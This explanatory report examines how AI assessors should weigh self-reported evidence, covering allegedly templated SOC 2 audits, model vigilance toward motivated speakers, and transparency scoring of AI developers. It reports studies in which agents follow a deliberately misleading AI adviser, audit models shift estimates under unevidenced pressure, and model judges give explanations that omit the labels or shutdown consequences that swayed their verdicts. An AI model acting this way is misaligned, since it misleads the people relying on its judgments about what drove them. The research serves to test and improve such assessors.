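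In all 259 Type II drafts, the results stated that the auditor couldn't test how the company deletes a departing customer's data, because no customer had left. If each company had an independent 5% chance of losing a customer during the audit period, the probability that none of the 259 lost one would be about one in 600,000. With a 1% chance for each company, it would be about 7%.

The drafts also reported no security incidents, each in a sentence missing the same word. DeepDelver grants that 259 companies might have gone a few months without an incident. The missing word shows that the sentence came from a common source, but the claim about departing customers is stronger evidence that the source was wrong about some of the companies.

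| What matches across reports | Innocent explanation | How much it should worry an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| List of controls | Shared standard or platform | Very little |
| Description of systems | Similar companies using the same cloud provider | Somewhat, if even the details match |
| Test procedures and sample sizes | An audit firm's usual method | More, if the companies differ in size and risk |
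| Test results | Standard wording for a common outcome | A lot, if the outcome is unlikely at so many companies |
| Results written before the company described itself | Placeholder text in a draft | A lot, if the final report is the same |

Identical text is usually a reason to discount the report but not the supplier. A small software company may have bought a package from a platform with famous customers and believed that the auditors were doing their work. The assessor should treat the company roughly as if it had no report, because a copied report contains almost no information about whether the company's security is good.

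### Comparing files across suppliers

A buyer reading one SOC 2 report can't tell that hundreds of others are the same. In guidance for its own peer reviews, the AICPA likewise warns that a single file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees signs of elevated risk, such as unreasonably short engagements, may compare about five reports with each other and with the previous year's.

A reviewer who reads five reports will catch a firm that copies every report, but might miss one that copies only some. Suppose an audit firm with many clients copies 30% of its reports from the same template. A random sample of five reports contains at least two copies only 47% of the time, compared with 85% for a sample of ten. Enrolled firms have a peer review only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), so buyers may rely on many bad reports before the next review.

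An AI assessor can easily compare every report it holds. It should first group the reports by audit firm and compliance platform, then remove company names and the passages that professional standards prescribe. Most of the remaining text should differ from report to report. DeepDelver had trouble comparing pages by eye because longer company names and larger logos pushed identical sentences onto different pages. Simple text searches found the matches immediately.

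This kind of check needs access to many files. A buyer can compare its own suppliers' reports, and a firm that assesses suppliers for many buyers can compare far more. But SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, so the assessor may need permission to keep them and compare them. A model that is given only one supplier's file, with no record of the others, will miss the pattern however carefully it reads.

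Language models have also made it easier for a platform to reword every report so that no two sentences match. The assessor should therefore compare facts as well as wording, for instance by counting how many of an audit firm's clients had no incidents, no departing customers and no failed controls. Duflo and colleagues did something similar when they counted the readings that fell just below the limit. Someone who invents data can add random variation too, but has to know what realistic variation looks like.

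Contradictions within a single report are another useful sign. In one of the leaked drafts, according to DeepDelver, the company wrote in its own detailed description that the audit covered all five categories, from security to privacy, but the auditor's tests covered only security. A model that checks each claim in the description against the list of tests should catch this without seeing any other report.

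The assessor should also notice when documents that seem separate come from one template. DeepDelver describes a web page that listed a customer's security measures and was ready to publish before the customer had done any work. Delve's software later used the company's standard policies to answer about 70% of a buyer's security questionnaire. If this account is right, a buyer could have received a policy, a web page and a completed questionnaire that all reported a penetration test (a simulated attack on the company's systems) that nobody had done.

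### What a visit or a direct check adds

Comparing files can show that a report is probably unreliable, but not what is true at the company. In Gujarat, someone had to take another sample from the chimney to find that out. The repeat visits were unannounced, whereas plants knew the dates of their regular audits and could run their filters or reduce the load on their boilers on those days. An assessor should remember that results from an announced visit describe a day the plant could prepare for.

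Many security controls are easier to check than chimney emissions, because software can read the settings directly. With limited access to the supplier's systems, an agent could see whether laptops are encrypted and when the company last removed a former employee's account. A screenshot from the supplier would be weaker evidence, for the same reasons that auditors prefer evidence they obtain themselves. Checking some controls still requires an action or a conversation. The only convincing way to test a backup is to restore something from it, and asking a board member is a better way to confirm that a meeting took place than reading the minutes.

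Asking for the underlying document is an easier first step. DeepDelver writes that many large customers accepted the company's SOC 2 report without looking at it, but others asked follow-up questions the company couldn't answer honestly, and some of those deals fell through. This is one person's account, though it is unflattering to that person. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* also urges buyers to interpret SOC 2 reports, not just collect them.

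IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) suggests that companies wanting to check their own claims pick 5 to 10 controls at random and verify that current evidence exists for each. It also advises asking the compliance platform what the auditor can see and at what stage, and confirming that the auditor designed its own tests. A buyer could ask the same of its suppliers. A small sample is likely to expose widespread fabrication but can easily miss a few gaps. Ten random checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one control without real evidence if 30% of a supplier's controls lack it, but only a 40% chance if 5% do.

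Direct checks on a random sample of suppliers would also show the assessor how reliable each auditor is, which it can't learn from documents. Suppose a buyer checks 20 suppliers with clean reports from one audit firm and finds serious gaps at ten of them, then checks 20 from another firm and finds gaps at one. The assessor should then be about 50% confident in the next supplier with a clean report from the first firm, and much more confident in one with a clean report from the second. With only 20 checks, the second firm's true failure rate could still be as high as 20%, but even this rough estimate is better than giving every clean report the same weight.

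## Do language models discount interested sources?

A developer can tell an AI assessor to be wary of what a supplier writes, but the instruction helps only if the model can work out how wary to be. Psychologists call this motivational vigilance, the ability to judge how far to believe a speaker by considering what they want and stand to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models for this ability in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, using methods psychologists had developed for people.

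### A benchmark for discounting a speaker

Wu and colleagues compared the models with a mathematical account of how a rational listener would treat advice. It starts with the speaker, who cares about two rewards:

speaker's goal = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The better a recommendation serves the speaker's goal, the more likely the speaker is to make it. The listener reasons backwards from the recommendation using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that this speaker would recommend the product if it is good, divided by the probability if it is bad.

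Suppose a consultant can recommend a safety-training firm to the stamping plant or say nothing. Hiring the firm is worth +2 to the plant if the firm is good and −2 if it is bad, and silence is worth 0 to everyone. The consultant's odds of recommending the firm are e raised to the value of the goal.

| Consultant | Commission | Recommends a good firm | Recommends a bad firm | Plant's belief that the firm is good, from 50% |
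|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly benevolent (λ = 0.9) | None | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Mostly benevolent (λ = 0.9) | Worth 4 | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Mostly selfish (λ = 0.2) | None | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Mostly selfish (λ = 0.2) | Worth 4 | 97% | 94% | 51% |

The commission barely changes the value of the benevolent consultant's advice, but it makes the selfish consultant's advice almost worthless. A company describing itself to a buyer is usually in a position like that of the consultant in the bottom row. But the benchmark covers only motives. A company that risks a fine for a false emissions figure deserves more belief than the table suggests, unless the speaker's reward already accounts for the expected fine.

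### Short scenarios

The simplest experiment tested whether models treat advice differently from information they happen to come across. Two copies of the same model estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a series of images, and one copy had clearer images. The other copy then saw either that copy's advice, which didn't have to be honest, or its actual estimate. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet adjusted their own estimates more in response to the actual estimate than to the advice, as people do. An assessor that did the same would give more weight to an internal email that came out in a lawsuit than to a press release.

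In the main experiment, a romantic partner, close friend, neighbor or stranger recommended a product, such as a credit card, and received a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 for doing so. Wu and colleagues asked each model how much it trusted each person, how attractive each bonus was and, after the recommendation, how good the product was. They then checked how well the benchmark predicted the third answer from the first two.

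| Models | Average correlation with the benchmark |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 to 0.91 |
| o1 and o3-mini (reasoning models) | 0.71 to 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 0.33 |
| Three small open-weight models | 0.29 to 0.61 |

The best models took speakers' motives into account. But a high correlation shows only that a model discounted the right speakers more, not that it discounted them by the right amount. A model whose discounts were all half as large as they should be could still have a correlation close to 1.

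DeepSeek-R1's correlation also depended on its role. It was 0.79 when the model received the recommendation and −0.14 when the model was helping a user who had received one. An AI assessor normally works for a buyer, so developers should test it in that role.

### Real sponsorships

Wu and colleagues then gave three of the models transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlation with the benchmark fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight, but never above 0.31.

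This doesn't necessarily mean that the models believed the advertisements. Every segment was paid for, so the incentives may have varied much less than in the scenarios with bonuses ranging from $0 to $1,000. The transcripts also contain information about the products, and a sensible reader would use some of it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may also have been judging the speakers' competence, which the benchmark doesn't account for.

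Length probably explains part of the drop, since the benchmark usually fitted the shortest quarter of transcripts better than the longest. That is a bad sign for long company reports. *Reading Is Not Using* also found that models could locate a disclosure in such reports without giving it measurable weight.

None of these experiments involved an organization under assessment. The sponsorships are more like a supplier's file, because both are polished and the reader has to keep the source's incentive in mind. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

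### A salesperson's word against the price list

*Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) tested newer models on claims that company records could contradict. In each of 100 tasks, the model read the transcript of a sales call and decided whether the lead was worth pursuing. The salesperson said in every call that the installation date was feasible, and in 76 calls that the order fitted the customer's budget. In 31 cases, the company's price list or installation policy showed that such a claim was false. Given only the transcripts, seven models each accepted the false claim in 87% to 97% of these cases. Claude Fable 5.1 accepted it in 29 of the 31.

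The counts make this weaker evidence of gullibility than it looks. The salesperson claimed that the order fit the budget in 57 of the 77 calls where it did (74%) and in 19 of the 23 where it didn't (83%). The likelihood ratio is about 0.9, so the claim was worthless as evidence. But most orders did fit the budget, so a model that ignored the salesperson would still have done best to guess that each order fit. The models should have pointed out that the verdict rested on an unchecked claim, but the task doesn't seem to have given them that option. Balakavi also acknowledges that the design can't prove the claims caused the errors.

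Giving a model the records didn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, got 41 of the 100 tasks exactly right from the transcript alone. When it also had the price list and the policy, it got only 18 right, because it began to report problems with orders that were fine. The score rose to 85 when the model only extracted the products, quantities, budget and deadline, and ordinary code compared them with the records.

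Stronger models need less help. Given the records and a set of narrow questions, Claude Sonnet 5 got 76 right when it made the comparisons itself and 80 when code made them.

A supplier's claims about quantities could go through the same process, although a salesperson, unlike the supplier, isn't being assessed. A model could extract the number of injuries from the stamping plant's report, and code could compare it with the labor inspectorate's figure. This works only where the records and an exact rule exist, so it wouldn't help check a claim of "rigorous commitment" to safety.

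### Bad advice in the middle of a task

An agent that searches the web can also encounter someone trying to steer it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) treat vigilance as the ability to decide which information to use and which to discard, and measure it by how much an adviser changes an agent's success rate.

The agents had to find a safe download when some websites had viruses, choose the best deal from online listings that included a scam, or pick the one code change that fixed a security flaw. The adviser was another model, GPT-5, which had the right answer and tried either to help the agent or to mislead it, without revealing which. In an October 2026 version of the study, six models succeeded about 71% of the time without advice. Misleading advice reduced this by 41 percentage points, and helpful advice raised it by 20.

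Being good at a task didn't reliably protect an agent from misleading advice. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the correlation between success without advice and success under misleading advice was 0.28, which wasn't statistically significant. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The six models also had similar average success rates, so the study provides little evidence about larger differences in ability. Wu and colleagues included much smaller models and found them clearly less vigilant.

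The agents often recognized bad advice, but only when asked to rate it. Robinson and colleagues had them score each suggested action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal). Misleading suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The researchers therefore blame misplaced trust more than an inability to evaluate the advice.

They tried two remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, splits the decision into steps:

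1. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends.
2. Another query rates that action without seeing the adviser's message.
3. A third query chooses an action without seeing the message or the rating.
4. A formula raises or lowers the agent's trust in the adviser according to the rating. If the two actions differ, the agent follows the adviser only if its trust exceeds its estimated success rate without advice.

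The success rates below follow from the reported averages. The last column assumes that half of all advisers are helpful.

| | Misleading advice | Helpful advice | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% | 61% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% | 62% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% | 70% |
| No adviser | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The warning led the agent to reject almost as much good advice as bad. The harness did much better, but with equal numbers of helpful and misleading advisers, the agent would have done just as well without any advice. One reason is that the harness lets the agent follow a suggestion only if its rating is high. If trust starts at 0.5 and the agent succeeds 70% of the time on its own, a single suggestion needs a rating of about 0.9. If 80% of advisers were helpful, an agent with no remedy would succeed 79% of the time and one with the harness about 73%. How much protection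 an agent needs therefore depends on how often its sources mislead it.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate an agent's readiness to give in from its sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell good challenges from bad ones. Suppose one assessor accepts 90% of a supplier's justified corrections and 60% of its unjustified ones, while another accepts 60% and 22%. Under the theory's standard assumptions, the two have the same sensitivity, and the second looks more discerning only because it is harder to persuade. A developer who tested only with misleading suppliers would miss this, because the test would not show that the second assessor also rejects more justified corrections.

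The tasks in *Under the Influence* involve scams and software, and the adviser knows the answer and lies about it. Companies more often select or embellish facts. The harness's second step is still a useful idea for an assessor, who could use one query to extract the claim that injuries fell by 40% and another to weigh the accident records without the company's prose about them. This works only if the file contains those records.

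### Pressure on an auditor's estimate

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, had models assess a fictional manufacturer's figures. Each model played a senior associate on an audit and estimated how much the company should hold in reserve. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected about $1.95 million. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and reasoning level, covering OpenAI's GPT-6, Anthropic's Claude 5.5, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

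Before applying any pressure, Wang had every model assess each case in two versions. One contained only management's explanation for the low figure, and the other added three supporting documents that management had provided, such as a signed agreement. On the scale below, 0 is the company's figure and 100 is the middle of the audit team's expected range.

| Setting | Explanation only | With management's documents |
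|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 100 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 100 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 83 | 24 |

The models gave management's unsupported explanation little weight, as auditing standards require, but they disagreed widely about the documents. In the example, a score of 30 corresponds to a reserve of about $1.2 million and a score of 87 to about $1.8 million. The experiment shows that a buyer's choice of model could matter a great deal when a supplier provides plausible documents that nobody has confirmed. It can't show which model was right, because the cases have no correct answer.

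Wang then told each model, without giving new evidence, that someone considered its estimate too high or too low. A challenge from an engagement partner (the senior auditor in charge) moved the average estimate significantly in nine of the 12 settings. Challenges from a colleague of equal rank and from a reviewer at another audit firm each did so in seven, though the colleague's count drops to three after a correction for the number of tests. Compared with a neutral request to confirm the estimate, the partner's challenge moved Claude Opus 5.5's estimate by about 5 points and that of Gemma 4 with reasoning by 67.

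The client's chief financial officer (CFO) had much less influence. When the CFO called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it. Claude Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of trials and Qwen3.8 in about a quarter. Under pressure from colleagues, the GPT-6 models and Opus moved almost only towards the more cautious figure, while Sonnet, Haiku and Gemma moved in either direction.

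Some messages also hinted at a reward, with the partner mentioning an upcoming promotion or the CFO mentioning a job at the client. Compared with messages that contained an irrelevant remark of similar length, the hints reduced movement by an average of 5.8 points and made the models 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter upwards. The hints also praised the model's work, and Wang found that praise alone may account for some of the reduced movement.

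Models may have accepted the salesperson's claim but resisted the CFO because the audit gave them an independent expectation to start from, a role that called for skepticism, and a challenger who offered no facts. In the sales calls, the salesperson's claim was the only information about whether the order fitted the budget. Wang didn't test pressure in the form of arguments and documents, which a supplier appealing a low score would probably send. The results do suggest that a buyer should also guard against its own staff, since a purchasing manager who wants a supplier approved might move the score more easily than the supplier could.

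Wang proposes telling the model to treat any challenge without evidence, whoever makes it, as a request for evidence and not a reason to revise. Nobody has tested this instruction in the audit task. Wang also recommends logging the whole exchange, because when a model changed its estimate, it usually recalculated it from the case materials and mentioned the challenger in only a minority of its explanations.

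### Influences that judges don't mention

Other experiments have also found that models' explanations leave out things that affected their judgments. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six older models choose the better of two answers or stories. They attached invented labels to the texts, such as "human" and "LLM", then swapped them. Swapping these labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first text by 6 percentage points for factual answers and 16 for stories. With the labels "expert" and "unknown", the difference was 18 points for factual answers. The models mentioned the labels in at most 2% of their explanations.

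Marioriyad and colleagues treat any effect of the labels as a bias, since the labels had nothing to do with quality. But an AI assessor should take into account who wrote a document. It may also give weight to a description that anyone could add, such as "prepared by independent experts", without mentioning this in its explanation. A developer can test for this by swapping the labels on otherwise identical files.

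Telling a model to ignore the source may remove skepticism that an assessor needs. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models judging the credibility of news articles relied heavily on the outlet's name. When the models were told to weigh only the evidence in the article, a measure of how far the name overrode the content fell from 1.79 to 0.05. Ignoring the source is appropriate when judging writing quality, but an assessor that followed the same instruction would treat a company's injury count and an inspector's as equally reliable.

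A better test would measure how much weight the assessor gives each source. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) does this with numerical estimates and varies whether a source discloses a conflict of interest. Its index is

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (one source's figure − average of the other sources)

If outside sources' figures for the plant's injuries average ten, the plant reports four, and the model estimates six, the index is (6 − 10) ÷ (4 − 10), or 0.67, which means the model gave the plant's figure two-thirds of the weight.

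Model judges may also be more lenient when the prompt states the consequences of their verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models label AI-written responses as safe or unsafe. Some prompts added that low-scoring models would be retrained or shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. On average, each addition reduced the share of responses labelled unsafe by about 3 percentage points. The largest drop in the main results was from 33.1% to 23.3%, for borderline responses judged by a version of DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in that model's written reasoning.

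The evidence for general leniency is weaker than the largest drop suggests. On one of the two safety benchmarks, DeepSeek-R1 became stricter about as often as it became more lenient. The study also concerns AI outputs, not companies. But a supplier could easily write that 300 workers would lose their jobs if it scored low, and that claim shouldn't change the assessor's estimate of whether the guards stay on the presses. A buyer can avoid this risk by leaving consequences out of the prompt, removing such appeals from the file, and deciding separately what to do about a low score.

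A judge can also agree with a subject's self-description without seeing it. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models to describe their own behavior. People and LLM judges then rated samples of the models' writing. For responsiveness (roughly, being an adaptable and engaged assistant), the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's.

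This trait was the only one of five with a clear link between self-descriptions and the judges' ratings, and the difference from people's ratings was barely significant (p = 0.04). Across all five traits, the average correlations were 0.13 with judges and 0.09 with people, so the finding may not hold up. The judges never read the self-descriptions, so the finding also doesn't show that a company could win them over by praising itself. Still, it gives buyers a reason not to validate an AI assessor by checking whether its scores match companies' ratings of themselves, particularly if the companies used language models to write those ratings.

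## AI developers assessed from their own reports

Outsiders rely mostly on what an AI developer chooses to publish about its training data, safety tests and protections against model theft. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. People decided the scores, but an AI agent helped search for evidence, so the index also offers a rare comparison of an agent and human experts doing the same job.

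### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The index has 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover its use after release. Each indicator has a definition, criteria and an example of an answer that would earn the point. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator, then discussed disagreements. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. If they had awarded the same share of points at random, they would have agreed on a little over half.

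In 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write a report covering all 100 indicators, and seven did. The team itself wrote reports for six others it considered too important to leave out, using what those companies had published. The remaining ten got no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company said its staff were too busy.

| Company | Score | Who wrote the first report |
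|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Index team |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit the reported average.)

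The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop probably comes from a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. These developers almost certainly still have the information, so not disclosing it counts against them.

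The share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). That edition came out in December 2025 and still appears to be the latest.

### What a point rewards

A developer earns a point by disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice works. For example, a developer that describes its security measures against model theft earns the point even if a competent thief could get past them.

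More companies described their safeguards than published evidence that the safeguards worked. Eight of the 13 companies listed the safeguards they had added in the later stages of training. Five explained which risk each safeguard addressed, and three published tests of how well the safeguards worked. None released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests. Twelve companies published evaluations of their model's abilities, but none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model can score well on questions that were in its training data without having the ability being tested.

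All the indicators also have equal weight. Publishing terms of use, which every company did, counts as much as testing for risks before release and publishing the results, which only four did. A buyer who treated the total as a safety score would give companies a lot of credit for routine paperwork.

One advantage of ignoring the content of a disclosure is that the index gives developers no reason to hide bad news. A developer earns the same point for publishing alarming risk results as for publishing reassuring ones. The index even includes indicators for reporting security incidents and misuse.

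The 2025 edition also lets a developer earn some points by stating that it doesn't have the information and naming the party that does. For example, a developer that rents computers from a cloud provider may not know how much energy they used. This rule is fairer than treating every gap as concealment, and outsiders learn whom to ask. But the developer's statement remains unverified until someone checks with the cloud provider.

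### How much it helps to write the report

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the reports, because a company can disclose facts that nobody could have found by searching. But companies willing to write a report may also be more open in general.

They checked this second explanation with six indicators on which a report couldn't have helped, because a company earns each point only by releasing something public, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points and the others averaged 3.5. Every company earned two of the points, by publishing its terms of use and a change log. On the other four indicators, the companies that wrote reports earned about 65% of the points and the others 38%. This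 gap of 27 percentage points is nearly as large as the overall gap of 29. Evidence from 13 companies and four indicators is weak, but it suggests that general openness could explain much of the difference.

The previous edition provides better evidence that reports matter. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the 100 indicators from 2023 but asked companies for reports instead of searching the web. The 14 developers in the 2024 edition disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The eight that had also been scored in 2023 all improved, by 19 points on average. Because the same eight companies are compared, differences in openness between companies can't explain the rise. Some of them were scored on newer models, but six months of ordinary progress seems unlikely to account for all of it.

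Companies can also gain by responding to their draft scores. In 2025 they clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.71 points before publication. That is more than the final gap between Google, in fifth place, and DeepSeek, in eighth. AI21 Labs rose from 47 to 66. Most of the score changes were responses to the companies, but a few came from the team making its scoring more consistent.

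These gains are a success if the aim is to get new information published, but they are a problem for anyone who uses the score to judge how responsibly a developer behaves. Two developers with identical practices could finish ten points apart because only one had staff to answer emails. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in.

The example answers probably helped too. Wan and colleagues note that almost every IBM disclosure copies the format of the examples they supplied. Copying the format makes the answers easier to score without making them less true. But a developer could now have a language model draft 100 answers in the right format, so good formatting will be a weaker sign of care than it was.

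The Stanford institutes that house the index also have a potential conflict of interest, because they have partnerships with IBM, which ranked first, and Google, which scored 41. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they didn't affect the scores. They also publish every company's report, so skeptical readers can rescore IBM themselves.

### An agent that searched company sources

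For the six companies without reports of their own, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched for evidence alongside the human team. It handled one indicator at a time, using a prompt that contained the definition, the criteria and the example answer. It could run up to ten searches and read PDFs. For each indicator, it returned a score of 0 or 1, a confidence level, the evidence with links, a list of what was missing and a justification. The team added the agent's relevant findings to the reports, but people decided all the published scores.

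Team members compared what each side had found. The table gives the average number of indicators per company.

| Part of the index | People found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|
| What went into the model (34 indicators) | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model itself (30) | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use after release (36) | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Total | 8 | 13 |

The agent did best where the facts were scattered over many web pages, as they often are for usage policies and ways to report problems. People did better on data and computing power. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the need to read a few technical documents closely. A newer model might well close that gap. Judging by these results, an agent is a valuable second searcher even after experts have spent weeks looking.

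The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and it often took an expert to tell the difference. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, or how often the agent's 0 or 1 matched the human score. A buyer would need both figures before letting an agent score alone. No complete list exists of what the companies had published, so nobody knows what the agent and the people both missed.

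The agent could search only company sources, such as a developer's website and GitHub pages. That is reasonable for an index of official disclosures, since a press report may be wrong and the company hasn't confirmed it. But it also meant the agent couldn't find any evidence from journalists that a company had broken its own policy. An assessor judging conduct would need to search outside sources too, and its developers couldn't assume that it would handle conflicting sources as well as the index's agent handled company pages.

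### Two other ways to score developers

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) automated the scoring in *AI Transparency Atlas*. Their system searches the web for a model's documentation and gives the passages to three language models, which each label a topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The system uses the majority label. Topics are weighted differently, and severe risks and safety tests account for 45% of the total. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

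The results can differ greatly from those of the transparency index. Mamirov and colleagues report that xAI achieved about 80%, whereas the index gave it 14 out of 100. The scores don't necessarily conflict, because Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1, while the index scored the earlier Grok 3. In addition, 34 of the index's 100 points are for data, computing power and other inputs, and xAI earned at most three of them. A developer that writes at length about safety tests but says little about its data could honestly score high in Mamirov and colleagues' review and low on the index.

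More seriously, Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scores. A vote among three model judges reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong 20% of the time about whether a topic is covered. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, but if all three make the same errors, it is still wrong 20% of the time. The three judges read the same search results, so they share any error caused by a document the search missed.

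Mamirov and colleagues recognize that developers may write their reports to raise their scores, but argue that the demand for specific detail and the three-way vote make this harder. In the climate questionnaires, however, GPT-4o-mini could make an answer more specific by inventing a figure, which gives reason to doubt that argument. Developers can also watch their scores on a live dashboard and see on which topics they lost points. Banks had a similar advantage with the rating agencies' software.

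A third approach is to look for public evidence that developers are keeping their promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for commitments made to the Biden administration. Wan and colleagues, who summarize the findings, report that evidence was scarcest for the commitment to secure model weights, which a thief could copy and run. Of the 16 companies that had signed, 11 had published nothing about that commitment by the end of 2024.

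The 2025 index found that eight of its 13 companies described how they protect their model weights. The two projects covered different groups of companies, but Wan and colleagues say disclosure improved partly because the index prompted companies to release new information. That is a good reason to ask developers narrow questions instead of waiting to see what they publish. It doesn't show that the weights became safer, because both projects counted statements without testing security.

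Describing a defense could help an attacker, so developers have a plausible excuse for saying nothing here. But Anthropic and Google both disclosed enough to earn this point, even though they cite security as a reason for withholding other information. An assessor should therefore give the excuse less weight when a developer won't describe its security measures even in general terms.

### Can a model fairly judge its own developer?

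A buyer comparing AI suppliers might well use an assessor built on one supplier's model. Claude, for example, could end up grading a safety report from Anthropic, its developer, or from OpenAI, a competitor. Researchers have studied a related problem, self-preference, in which an AI judge tends to favor its own output.

It is hard to measure, because a good model may prefer its own answers for the simple reason that they are better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, first scored answers from 20 models to 100 everyday questions. Answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one, with the pair shown in both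 orders. Yang and colleagues calculated

self-preference = how often the judge picks its own answer − how often it picks a given answer when comparing two other models

where a pick counts only if the judge makes the same choice in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, a self-preference of 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own only 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%, or −0.23. In all, eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference.

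These figures depend on the accuracy of the quality scores. If GPT-5 and Gemini tend to overrate Claude's answers, Claude could be right to prefer the alternatives and still appear biased against itself. Yang and colleagues had people check 1,000 answers, chosen to be hard to tell apart, and the people and the automated method agreed on 80% of pairs about whether the two answers were equal. That is respectable, but it leaves room for errors that favor particular models. A judge may also favor answers written in its own style without recognizing them as its own.

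In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style altogether by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeat the task 30 times. The models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's highly. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

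The judges then saw selections labeled as either their own or another language model's, and half the labels were false. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, and which model had actually made them had no detectable effect. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's, and six of the ten judges did both. In a follow-up with research proposals rated from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

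None of this shows how a model treats the company that made it. If Claude judged Anthropic's safety report, it would not be grading its own answer to a question, even if it had helped draft the report, and it would see Anthropic's name on the cover rather than a label saying the work was its own. A model might grade its developer leniently, or more harshly to avoid looking partial. Nobody appears to have tested this on company reports. The agent in the transparency index provides only limited evidence. When it searched Anthropic's sources, it missed information on nine indicators and found more than people did on 13, compared with averages of 7.8 and 13 for the other five companies. These results show no sign of favoritism, but they concern searching rather than grading, and only one company.

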